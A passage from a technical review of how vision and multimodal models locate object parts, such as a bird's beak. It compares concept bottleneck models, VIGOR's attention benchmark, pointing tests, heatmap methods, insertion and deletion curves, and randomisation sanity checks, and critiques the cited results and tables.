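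A concept bottleneck model that used only the object score classified 64.90% of CUB's birds correctly, compared with 65.05% for the full CLIP score. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that evidence from the object dominates on CUB. But given the AUC of 0.533, it is at least as likely that the object score still contains most of the context. The weight applies to a whole head, so a head that often highlights the right part also contributes its values from the background.

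*PEEB*, a model from 2024, compares descriptions with individual parts instead of the whole image. It starts from OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from text. For each of 12 part names, *PEEB* selects the patch vector that matches the name best, then compares this vector with the description of that part for every species. The score of species c is

$$s(c)=\sum_{p=1}^{12}e_p\cdot t_{c,p}$$

where $e_p$ is the processed vector for part p and $t_{c,p}$ is the vector of its description. A user can add a species by writing 12 descriptions. In one example, *PEEB* mistook an eastern bluebird for an indigo bunting. The researchers copied the bunting's descriptions, changed those for the throat and wings, and added the result as a new species, which the model then chose correctly.

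Swapping the descriptions between species tests whether a classifier uses the text. *PEEB*'s accuracy on CUB fell from 64.33% to 0.88%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's classifier, which also receives the species names, fell only from 53.78% to 52.88%. This is strong evidence that *PEEB* uses the descriptions, but swapping them can't show which part of the image it compares them with. The boxes that *PEEB* displays aren't independent evidence of this either, because it learned to predict them from the output of a larger version of OWL-ViT instead of from human annotations.

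A manual check of 20 species found that 45% of the descriptions generated by GPT-4 didn't fit the bird. *PEEB* can still use a false description if its vector happens to separate one species from the others, but the text would then work more like an arbitrary code for the species than a reason for the prediction. Correcting some of the false descriptions raised accuracy for the affected species by 10 points, so true descriptions seem to help. *PEEB* may also give a score to a part that the photograph doesn't show.

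### Unseen classes and missing object masks

A concept can match the right kind of part on the wrong object. In a photograph of a person holding a fish, "streamlined head" may match both heads, and the person's head then counts as evidence for the fish. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* addresses this with OA-CBM, which predicts a mask of the target object and multiplies each concept's map by it before computing the concept's score. OA-CBM learns from part masks, whereas PF-CBM learns from keypoints.

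The paper's two datasets combine existing part masks with generated descriptions. PartAttrImageNet uses 40 of PartImageNet's classes. OA-CBM trains on 25, the "seen" classes, and the other 15 test whether it can locate parts on unfamiliar objects. PartAttrCUB covers 70 bird species and eight parts. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, and species that look alike in one part share a description of it, as California, herring and western gulls do for the body.

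In *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, the researchers checked samples by hand, but some descriptions can't fit every photograph of a species. One description of gull heads includes "seasonal fine brown penciling", which is present for only part of the year.

The slides for *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* define three protocols:

- Oracle-Obj: the model receives the object's mask and its category.
- Oracle-All: the model receives the mask but not the category.
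- Pred-All: the model receives neither.

For each protocol, the paper combines the mean IoU on seen classes, s, and on unseen classes, u, into a harmonic mean:

$$h=\frac{2su}{s+u}$$

A low score on either group pulls h down, so a model can't hide poor results on unseen classes behind good ones on seen classes. The supplement compares several image and text encoders. OA-CBM is the combination of CLIP's image encoder with the language model Llama 3 as text encoder, and DINOv3.txt is a version of DINOv3 trained to match text. These are the values of h:

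| Encoders | Oracle-Obj, ImageNet parts | Oracle-All, ImageNet parts | Pred-All, ImageNet parts | Pred-All, CUB parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.1 | 24.8 | 22.9 | 9.8 |
| DINOv3.txt | 56.0 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 29.3 |
| DINO with Llama 3 | 51.7 (printed as 57.8) | 22.6 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| OA-CBM | 51.4 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 20.8 |

The supplement lists an h of 57.8 as the best result, but the scores printed next to it, s = 74.0 and u = 39.7, give an h of 51.7, which is below DINOv3.txt's. Unless one of those two scores is the misprint, DINOv3.txt did best under the easiest protocol.

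OA-CBM's score drops from 51.4 to 37.0 when it isn't given the category, but only from 37.0 to 35.7 when it must also locate the object. Its predicted object masks therefore seem good enough on these photographs, and the harder problem is finding the right concept without knowing what the object is. Llama 3 helps mainly with unseen classes. Under Pred-All, it raises CLIP's score on unseen ImageNet classes from 15.1 to 29.9 but slightly lowers the score on seen classes, from 46.9 to 44.1. On bird parts, however, DINOv3.txt clearly outperforms OA-CBM.

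Training on part masks may explain much of OA-CBM's lead over earlier models. When the text names only the part, such as "head", OA-CBM has a mean IoU of 46.5 on ImageNet parts under Pred-All, according to the slides, against 6.3 for the model it is compared with. In the supplement, CLIP with its own text encoder scores 51.7 on the same test. That version of CLIP was presumably trained on the masks too, while the model that scored 6.3 was not. The supplement also lists 46.5 for CUB, but the slides list 30.9, so the supplement's figure is probably a copying error.

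The encoders also rank differently on localisation than on accuracy. With ten concepts per class, DINOv2.txt was the most accurate of the five versions tested on CUB, at 76.9%, but its h on bird parts under Pred-All was 5.4. OA-CBM reached 63.3% accuracy and an h of 20.8.

The effect of the object mask is even clearer because the rest of the model is unchanged. According to a third-party summary of *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, adding the mask raised h from 12.9 to 35.7 on ImageNet parts and from 6.6 to 20.8 on bird parts. Accuracy on CUB went from 63.2% to 63.3%.

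## Testing multimodal language models

A multimodal language model follows instructions, so a tester can ask it to mark the cardinal's beak. The model replies with the coordinates of a point or box, which the tester compares with a mask of the beak. This works even with closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose developers give outsiders access only to the output. With an open model, the tester can also draw a heatmap of its attention to the image as it processes the word "beak".

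A model can pass a pointing test and fail a heatmap test, or the reverse. Pointing shows whether the model can find a beak on request, but not what it relied on when it identified the bird. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports that drawing a box around an object and recognising it depend on largely different attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. Of the ten heads that mattered most for each task, at most two were the same. A heatmap comes from the model's own processing, but an image patch can get a lot of attention without affecting the answer.

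### Pointing on request

Models point to whole objects much more reliably than to parts. In *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs*, Jhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned PACO's annotations into requests such as "Point to the handle of the knife" and counted a point as a hit if it fell inside the mask. Molmo-7B hit 85.4% of the objects but 48.7% of the parts, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 83.8% and 40.7%. A baseline for each group would show how much of the gap comes from the parts' smaller size.

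Models often mark a whole object when asked to locate one part of it. For example, a model asked for a mug's handle is likely to return a box around the mug, according to *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*. The paper attributes this to training data that mostly describes entire objects, and to models that look for a part in a single step instead of finding the object first. When training their own model, the researchers gave one of the rewards only if the part's box was inside the object's box and smaller than it. A tester can use the same check to distinguish models that confuse a part with its object from those that miss the object.

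Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, tested eight models, most of them closed, on 28 photographs of tools and 19 computer-rendered objects such as cameras and ovens. Each target was a single point, and a hit was any answer within 15% of the image's diagonal. The baseline always answers with the centre of the image. Distances are relative to the size of the image, and lower is better:

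| Model | Hits, photographs | Mean distance, photographs | Hits, renders | Mean distance, renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0.0226 | 47.4% | 0.2226 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 0.0356 | 68.4% | 0.1744 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.0631 | 42.1% | 0.2363 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.0955 | 42.1% | 0.2262 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.9% | 0.1327 | 36.8% | 0.2693 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.6% | 0.1367 | 73.7% | 0.2069 |
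| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 0.1620 | 36.8% | 0.2485 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 0.1765 | 57.9% | 0.2089 |
| Always the centre | 92.9% | 0.0968 | 94.7% | 0.1438 |

Opus 5 hit all 28 targets in the photographs, but the baseline hit 26, and their mean distances were almost the same. The hit rate is misleading because the targets were so close to the middle of the image, spread over only 32% of its width and 14% of its height. Sattigeri set the threshold by hand before seeing any results and discovered the problem only by scoring the baseline.

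Opus 5 may have pointed to the correct handle, even though its distance was similar to that of the baseline, which always points at the centre. The targets in the photographs were grasp points, and a tool's handle can be long, so a model could point to the correct handle and still be some way from the annotated point. Scoring the answers against a mask of the handle would show whether it did. Fable 5's distance is less than a quarter of the baseline's, which is hard to explain unless the model was finding the right place.

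On the renders, no model beat a fixed guess at the centre on either measure. The targets included buttons on remote controls and a keyboard, so some answers may have been on a button other than the annotated one. With only 19 objects, a few such cases would noticeably change the averages, but they probably can't explain why all eight models did worse than the fixed guess.

Sattigeri also asked which motion a robot should use on each rendered object. When the question didn't name the part to act on, the models chose the right motion for 16% to 47% of the objects. For a camera, they described how to pick it up, but the expected answer was to push its button. When the question named the part, they were right for 68% to 95% of the objects. Sattigeri concludes that the models can choose the right motion for a part but have trouble finding the part. But the question that didn't name the part was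 also ambiguous, because picking up a camera is a sensible answer to it.

GPT-5 did best with named parts, at 95%, even though the points it gave on the same images were further from the correct part than the centre was. It may not have needed to find the part, since the word "button" already suggests pushing. Sattigeri acknowledges that a model could succeed by matching parts to their usual actions. Running the questions without images would show how often the models can do this.

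### How VIGOR reads a model's attention

*VIGOR* tests a model's attention on concepts ranging from colours to actions. It has 1,000 images with 31,433 masks for 3,011 concepts. Two of its three authors, Li and Peng, also developed DEAL.

The researchers started with 21,352 candidate concepts from existing datasets and captions. Three language models filtered the list, and a concept stayed if at least two of them voted for it. The filter removed anything that combines simpler concepts, such as "red lips" or "yellow wheel". *VIGOR* can therefore test "red" and "beak" separately, but not whether a model connects the colour with the part.

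About 18,000 of the masks come from existing datasets. Five tools proposed candidates for the other 13,395. Three produce segmentations, one draws CLIP heatmaps, and one averages attention maps from three multimodal language models. Three multimodal language models then verified the proposals. Each chose the best one or rejected them all, and a mask entered the dataset only if at least two chose it. All three verifiers made the same decision in 18.3% of cases.

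Three people rated 500 of these decisions, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive. They agreed with one another in 77.8% of cases on a good-or-bad scale. Unrelated ratings would still have agreed about 57% of the time because most were positive. The masks seem good enough to compare models, but roughly one rating in eight was negative, so even a perfect model would probably fall well short of 100%.

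Different models mention different things when they describe an image. To test them all on the same concepts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write one caption per image that includes every annotated concept, then gave each model the image with its caption. The heatmap for concept c is the attention from the concept's words to the image, averaged over all layers and heads:

$$S_c(p)=\frac{1}{LH|T_c|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t\in T_c}\alpha_{l,h,t,p}$$

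Here $\alpha_{l,h,t,p}$ is the attention weight from text token t (a word or piece of a word) to image position p in head h of layer l. L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, and $T_c$ the set of tokens that express the concept.

### VIGOR's results

The researchers tested 26 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. InternVL3.5-14B had the best average precision (AP), at 31.2%, and InternVL3.5-38B had the best pointing accuracy, at 38.7%. The models clearly did better than random heatmaps, which scored 5.8% and 5.7% respectively, but even the best model's heatmap peak missed the annotated region in about three out of five cases.

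The table gives the best score at each level of concept, which isn't always from the same model:

| Level | Masks | Best AP | Random AP | Best pointing | Random pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive (colours, edges) | 1,993 | 39.6% | 4.0% | 48.9% | 3.9% |
| Intermediate (textures, materials, shapes) | 1,214 | 19.3% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.8% |
| Object (objects and parts) | 23,863 | 36.9% | 5.0% | 46.6% | 4.9% |
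| Scene (actions, spatial relations) | 4,363 | 34.2% | 17.7% | 40.8% | 17.3% |

Models score lowest on textures, materials and shapes, but their best pointing accuracy for these is 13 times chance, compared with 2.4 times for actions and relations. Ratios to chance favour small regions, however, and on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best models reach 23 for textures, materials and shapes, 28 for actions and relations, and 44 to 47 for the other two levels. *VIGOR* doesn't report parts separately from whole objects, so its object score can't show how well the models locate a part such as a beak.

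Larger models weren't consistently better. In the InternVL3.5 family, AP rose from 15.0% with 1 billion parameters to 28.8% with 2 billion, but was only 30.0% with 38 billion. Averaging attention over every head may hide some of the larger models' ability. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that only a handful of heads did most of the object localization in InternVL3.5-8B, so the average could consist largely of attention unrelated to location.

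AP also varied with depth, starting low in the early layers, peaking in the middle-to-late ones, and falling sharply near the end. In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer also differs from image to image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, no single layer ranked first for attention to the right region in more than 19.3% of cases. Using a fixed layer would therefore miss the best heatmap for most images, but choosing the best layer for each image would require the mask and inflate the score.

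Training a model to give better locations barely changed its attention. *VIGOR* tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL with such training:

| Model | AP | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.5% | 34.6% |
| with VLM-R1 training | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 35.6% |
| with Vision-R1 training | 28.6% | 35.8% |
| with ViGoRL training | 28.6% | 35.9% |

This would make sense if the training mainly affected the heads that produce coordinates, but *VIGOR* didn't look at individual heads. An average over all heads could also hide a large change in a few of them.

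Across 16 models, AP correlated at 0.70 with the average score on three hallucination tests, which check whether a model reports things that aren't in the image. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the real uncertainty is greater because many of the models belong to the same families. A newer or better-trained model could also score better on both measures without one causing the other. A stronger test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how well their attention matches the masks.

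### Does VIGOR measure the evidence a model used?

*VIGOR* defines a model's rationale as the image evidence it used during prediction. Its main test doesn't measure this, because the model being tested reads a caption that another model wrote instead of making its own prediction. If the heatmap highlights a beak, that shows the model connects the word "beak" with that part of the image, but the model might never have mentioned a beak on its own.

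The researchers checked whether unfamiliar wording explained the low scores. A model's AP correlated only weakly (0.33) with how predictable the captions were to that model, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

They also let eight models write their own captions and scored the annotated concepts each model mentioned. Average AP rose from 27.9% to 38.8%, and pointing accuracy from 35.0% to 47.8%. The researchers attribute the increase to models mentioning what they can easily recognise. The models ranked in much the same order as before, with rank correlations of 0.86 for AP and 0.83 for pointing. This supports the comparison between models, although the absolute scores depend heavily on who chooses the concepts.

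Even with a model's own caption, *VIGOR* takes its heatmap from one position too late. A language model chooses each word at the position before it, so in "a red beak" it chooses "beak" at "red". *VIGOR* uses the attention from "beak", which helps choose the words after it. To find out what led the model to write "beak", the tester should start at "red", though the model may have gathered the information even earlier.

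*VIGOR* uses attention as its main method because attention heatmaps matched the masks best. But a heatmap that correctly shows a model using a shortcut would match the mask poorly, so this choice assumes that models mostly rely on the right parts of the image, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test.

The other methods gave much lower scores. The best AP was 19.9% with Grad-CAM and 17.0% with LogitLens, which looks for the concept's word in the model's internal vector at each image position. The order of the models changed as well:

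| Model | AP, attention | AP, Grad-CAM | AP, LogitLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 31.2% | 17.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 11.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25.2% | 19.9% | 13.8% |

Qwen3-VL-2B ranks first under Grad-CAM but eighteenth of 26 under attention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ties for first under LogitLens but ranks third from last under Grad-CAM. Across the 23 models with both attention and Grad-CAM scores, the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.3.

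Some of attention's advantage could come from the masks, since one of the five tools that proposed them used attention maps. Its proposals were chosen most often for colours and edges. For InternVL3.5-8B, attention's AP is 2.5 times Grad-CAM's for colours and edges, compared with 1.9 times for objects and parts. This difference is consistent with masks that favour attention, but colours may also suit attention for other reasons, and the pattern is weaker or absent in some other models.

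The researchers address a related concern, that some verifiers belong to the same families as the models under test. They argue that this isn't directly circular because the verifiers only judge finished masks proposed by other tools, and because a majority vote limits any one family's influence. This argument is reasonable for the verifiers, but it doesn't cover the attention maps among the proposals. GLM-4.6V-Flash both contributed attention maps and served as a verifier. Repeating the comparison of methods with only the masks from existing datasets would remove the problem.

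*VIGOR* is more cautious in its appendix than in its definition of a rationale. The appendix acknowledges that a model may attend to a region without using it, and describes the results as measuring how well attention matches the masks. This narrower claim is well supported. Other researchers can also use the masks to test better heatmap methods.

### Heatmap methods on Qwen2-VL

Scores on parts alone are much lower. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) compared heatmap methods on PartImageNet in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*. In one of their examples, the heatmap for "duck neck" marks the duck's wing. They suspected that words the model has already generated distort the attention of later ones. Their method, PV-TAM, therefore takes the attention from the part's name in the prompt instead of from the answer.

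PV-TAM also corrects for the special markers that separate the image from the text. These markers have no visual meaning but produce attention maps of their own. If A is the map for the part's name and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the maps for the two neighbouring markers, the heatmap is

$$D=\max\Big(0,\;A-\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2)\Big)$$

These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, using the better version where the paper tested a method in two ways. The last column is the distance from the part to the nearest of up to five peaks, as a share of the image's size:

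| Method | Mass accuracy | Distance to nearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| PV-TAM | 9.67% | 0.065 |
| CAM | 8.47% | 0.072 |
| TAM | 8.29% | 0.110 |
| CP-LRP | 4.12% | 0.071 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46% | 0.162 |

Even with the best method, over 90% of the heatmap's value lay outside the part, but the paper gives no chance baseline. If the parts cover 5% of the image on average, PV-TAM scores about twice chance and attention rollout about half of chance. If they cover 10%, no method beats chance.

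The distance column is also lenient, because only the nearest peak counts. A heatmap with one peak on the duck's neck and four on its wing gets a perfect score.

PV-TAM also beat TAM, which uses the answer, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-1B, but TAM did better on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and on Qwen2-VL-2B, where it scored 8.13% to PV-TAM's 4.87%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PV-TAM's mass accuracy was 7.60%, but applying it to the words of the answer gave 8.42%, contrary to the theory about earlier words. The correction for markers has better support, since removing it lowered PV-TAM's mass accuracy on the same model from 7.60% to 4.27%.

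The paper also contains an error that makes its exact figures hard to trust. It reports the part's share of the heatmap's total value in two ways, once for the whole image and once for the foreground only. The second share can't be smaller, because the part is the same and the foreground's total is at most as large as the whole image's. But for PV-TAM on Qwen2-VL-7B, the paper gives 9.67% for the whole image and 7.26% for the foreground. Either the calculation differs from the stated definition or some figures are wrong.

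### When pointing and attention disagree

Wu and colleagues looked at cases in which both the answer and the box were wrong. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a tool for zooming in and tested it on V\*Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. They then selected the wrong answers for which the model's box had an IoU below 0.1 with the correct region, and measured the attention to each region R in every layer:

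$$s(R)=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p\in R}a_p}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}a_p}$$

Here $a_p$ is the attention to image position p, |R| is the number of positions in the region, and N is the number in the whole image. A value of 1 means the region gets no more attention than average.

In the middle layers, the correct region had a higher attention value than the box the model predicted. In the late layers, where the model produces the coordinates, attention shifted towards that incorrect box. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had found the right place but failed to turn it into coordinates. A second system, Pixel Reasoner, showed the same pattern.

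This is plausible, but the correct region always contains the object in question, while a wrong region may contain only background. The model could attend more to objects whatever the question is. Measuring attention to the same region with an unrelated question would test this.

The model still gave the wrong answer in all these cases, so attention to the right region wasn't enough. An earlier study, *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), found that several older models paid similarly strong attention to the correct region whether or not they answered correctly. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), accuracy on visual puzzles was higher when more attention went to the correct option, but even in the quarter of cases with the most attention, it was well below the human level of over 80%.

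### Better boxes and correct answers

If finding the right region helps a model answer, the model should locate that region better on questions it answers correctly. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOCUS*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the V\*Bench questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour, they separately asked the model to draw a box around the object. Its boxes were better for the questions it had answered correctly, and answer accuracy was lowest where the box missed the object entirely. Qwen3-VL-4B showed a similar pattern.

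The correlation doesn't show that better localisation caused the correct answers. A small, blurred or partly hidden object is harder to box and its colour is harder to name, so the two results would be correlated even if the model never used the location when answering. The box also comes from a separate request, and the model may have relied on a different part of the image when it answered the original question. Comparing objects of similar size and visibility would control for only some of the shared difficulty.

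Tao and colleagues also blacked out everything in the images except the relevant objects, without enlarging them, and accuracy rose from 79.58% to 85.86%. These percentages are consistent with 12 more correct answers on a set of 191 questions. Since the objects had no more detail than before, the gain shows that their surroundings had been lowering accuracy. But the masking also locates the objects for the model, so this test can't show how the model searches the full image.

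They then trained the model to find small cut-out pieces of an image in the full image. Varying the size of the pieces gives some of the best evidence that good boxes and good answers can come apart. RefCOCO measures how often the model draws an acceptable box around an object from a description:

| Training pieces | Correct boxes on RefCOCO | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.4% | 79.6% |
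| Large only | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| 70% tiny, 30% small | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| Tiny only | 74.4% | 86.9% |

Training on large pieces gave the best boxes but hardly improved the answers. Training on only tiny pieces made the boxes 10 points worse and the answers 7 points better. RefCOCO's objects are larger than the details in V\*Bench, and Tao and colleagues think the model trained on tiny pieces had become biased towards small boxes. Skill at boxing tiny objects could therefore still matter for V\*Bench, but a general score for drawing boxes is a poor guide to performance on V\*Bench.

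Results on attention are similarly mixed. Tao and colleagues measured the share of attention on the relevant objects, starting from where the model chooses the first token of its answer, which is closer to the decision than the attention *VIGOR* uses. This share rose after training with cut-out pieces. Training with descriptions of the same regions in words also raised V\*Bench accuracy, from 79.6% to 83.8%, but the share fell below that of the untrained model. By this measure, the model can evidently improve without attending more to the right place. Testing whether it needs that attention at all requires an intervention. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) weakened attention to the relevant region and found that accuracy fell.

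## Checking whether the model used the region it highlights

To find out whether the model used the highlighted region, a tester has to change the image or the model and record any change in the output. The result can disagree with a localisation test, and a hypothetical model shows why.

The model gives a photograph of a cardinal at a bird feeder a score of 1.0 for "northern cardinal". The score is the sum of contributions from five regions of equal size: 0.6 from the feeder, 0.2 from the body, 0.1 each from the beak and the crest, and nothing from the sky. Two methods each produce a heatmap for this score. From most to least important, Map A ranks the regions beak, crest, body, feeder, sky, and Map B ranks them feeder, body, beak, crest, sky.

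The model gets most of its evidence from the background, so an accurate map should fail the localisation test. Map B, the accurate one, fails because it peaks on the feeder, while map A passes because it peaks on the beak.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Deletion tests a heatmap's ranking by removing the highest-valued pixels first and recording the model's score after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The area under either curve is the average over N steps:

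$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is the image after step n and f is the model's score. A good heatmap has a small deletion area, because the score falls early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early. With one region per step, the two maps give:

| Step | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
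| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Map B does better on both insertion and deletion. Each insertion value here is 1 minus the deletion value only because the regions' contributions are additive. In a real model they interact, so a tester should report both the insertion and deletion areas.

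As with DEAL's "localizability", which is an insertion score, a good result means only that the heatmap matches the model.

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet's validation photographs. They changed 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and recorded the share of photographs that CLIP still classified correctly:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
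|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

CLIPSurgery assigns similar values across the object, which gave it the best IoU but hurts its deletion score. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first pixels deleted aren't the ones that matter most.

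A method with a negative difference isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a random order would probably have a negative difference too. The steps stop at half the image, so at step 20 the deletion test still shows 90% of the pixels and the insertion test only 10%. Such a table should therefore include a random order as a baseline.

A more basic problem is that the test images are unlike anything the model saw in training. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that this can make a model behave unexpectedly. If a grey patch covers a cardinal's beak, the score could fall because the patch is strange rather than because the beak is missing, or stay high because the outline of the patch still shows the beak's shape.

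The choice of replacement pixels also affects the result. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested a part-based classifier called PDiscoFormer by replacing the pixels of one bird part at a time and measuring how much evidence the classifier still assigned to that part. It assigned 66.0% of the original evidence when the pixels were replaced with the image's mean colour, 62.5% with noise and 108.4% with a blurred copy. A blurred red beak is still red, which may account for some of the difference. A tester should use at least two kinds of replacement and be wary of conclusions that hold for only one.

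### Randomising the model's weights

Some heatmaps look convincing but hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from output to input, and redrew the heatmaps after each step.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed, whether alone or combined with Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained model, so they could trace a beak neatly regardless of what the model does.

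The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. A bird's outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of the absolute values stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap method produces much the same maps for these networks as for properly trained ones, it can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

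Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail a sanity check because of the images chosen. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, heatmaps for a random network and a trained one could both reasonably highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps, but it shows that failing on ordinary photographs doesn't prove a method ignores the model.

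*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomising a model's layers from the output down favours heatmap methods with noisy gradients. The test can also score a heatmap higher for changing even when the model's output barely changes. The paper warns against choosing or rejecting a method on this test alone.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because randomising the weights would change the noise. A randomised copy of the model is probably more useful as a baseline for testing whether heatmaps land on a particular part. If the randomised model's heatmaps hit the beak in 15% of photographs and the trained model's hit it in 20%, learning isn't needed to explain most of the trained model's hits.

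### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Hesse and colleagues avoided unnatural test images by including images with missing parts in the training. Their computer-generated birds have a neutral body and five removable parts, with 4 designs for the beak, 3 for the eyes, 6 for the wings, 4 for the feet and 9 for the tail. They used 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

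The researchers removed a random number of parts from half the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of those species as correct. The training images therefore included birds without beaks, so if the network's score falls when a beak is removed, the fall is much easier to attribute to the missing beak.

The single-deletion test removes each part in turn and compares the fall in the score with the heatmap's total value on that part:

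$$SD=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two lists for image n. SD is 1 if the rankings of the parts from the heatmap and the removals are identical, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

A target-sensitivity test checks whether the heatmap depends on the class. The researchers pick two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The heatmap for each species should put more value on the parts which that species shares, and guessing would score 0.5. These are results for ViT-B/16:

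| Method | Single deletion | Equivalent rank correlation | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Chefer and colleagues (earlier version) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Even the best of these methods ranks the parts only moderately well. Grad-CAM does no better than chance on target sensitivity, so on this network its heatmap for one species is little help in identifying what sets that species apart. Scores also depend on the network. Grad-CAM's single-deletion score was 0.75 on VGG16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50. Retraining with a different random seed changed single-deletion scores by up to 0.03 in the cases the researchers checked, so a gap as small as the one between RISE and Chefer and colleagues' method should be treated with some caution.

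Removing one part at a time can miss redundant evidence. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird, removing either may barely change the model's score, and the test then penalizes a heatmap that marks both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the parts as if the model processed them separately.

The networks also ignored the background almost completely. Removing a background object lowered the score by less than 5% in nearly every case, as expected, because the objects are random and don't predict the species. FunnyBirds can therefore test whether a heatmap ranks bird parts correctly, but not whether it would reveal that a model relies on the feeder.

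### Changing pixels outside a concept's region

The same kind of intervention can test a concept score without a heatmap. A score for "white throat" should not change when only the parts of the photograph outside the throat change. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call this property locality and measure it in three ways.

*Locality leakage* is the largest change in a concept's score that an attacker can cause without touching the concept's region $L_j$:

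$$\max_{x'\,:\,x'=x\text{ on }L_j}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

Here $g_j$ is the score for concept j and x' is the altered image. *Locality intervention* instead uses real images and measures the largest difference in score between two that have the same label for the concept. *Locality masking* blacks out either the concept's own region or regions that belong to unrelated concepts, and records how much the score changes in each case.

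The first test used simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so a model could gain nothing from the wrong position. All the models still had a leakage of at least 0.4, and those with seven layers exceeded 0.9, although every model recognised the shapes perfectly.

But leakage allows any pixel pattern outside the region, including patterns that no photograph contains. It shows that the other pixels can change the score, not that they normally do. The results for masking look quite different:

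| Images | Model | Leakage | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard concept bottleneck | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Standard concept bottleneck | | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free concept bottleneck | | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| COCO | Standard concept bottleneck | | 0.144 | 0.095 |

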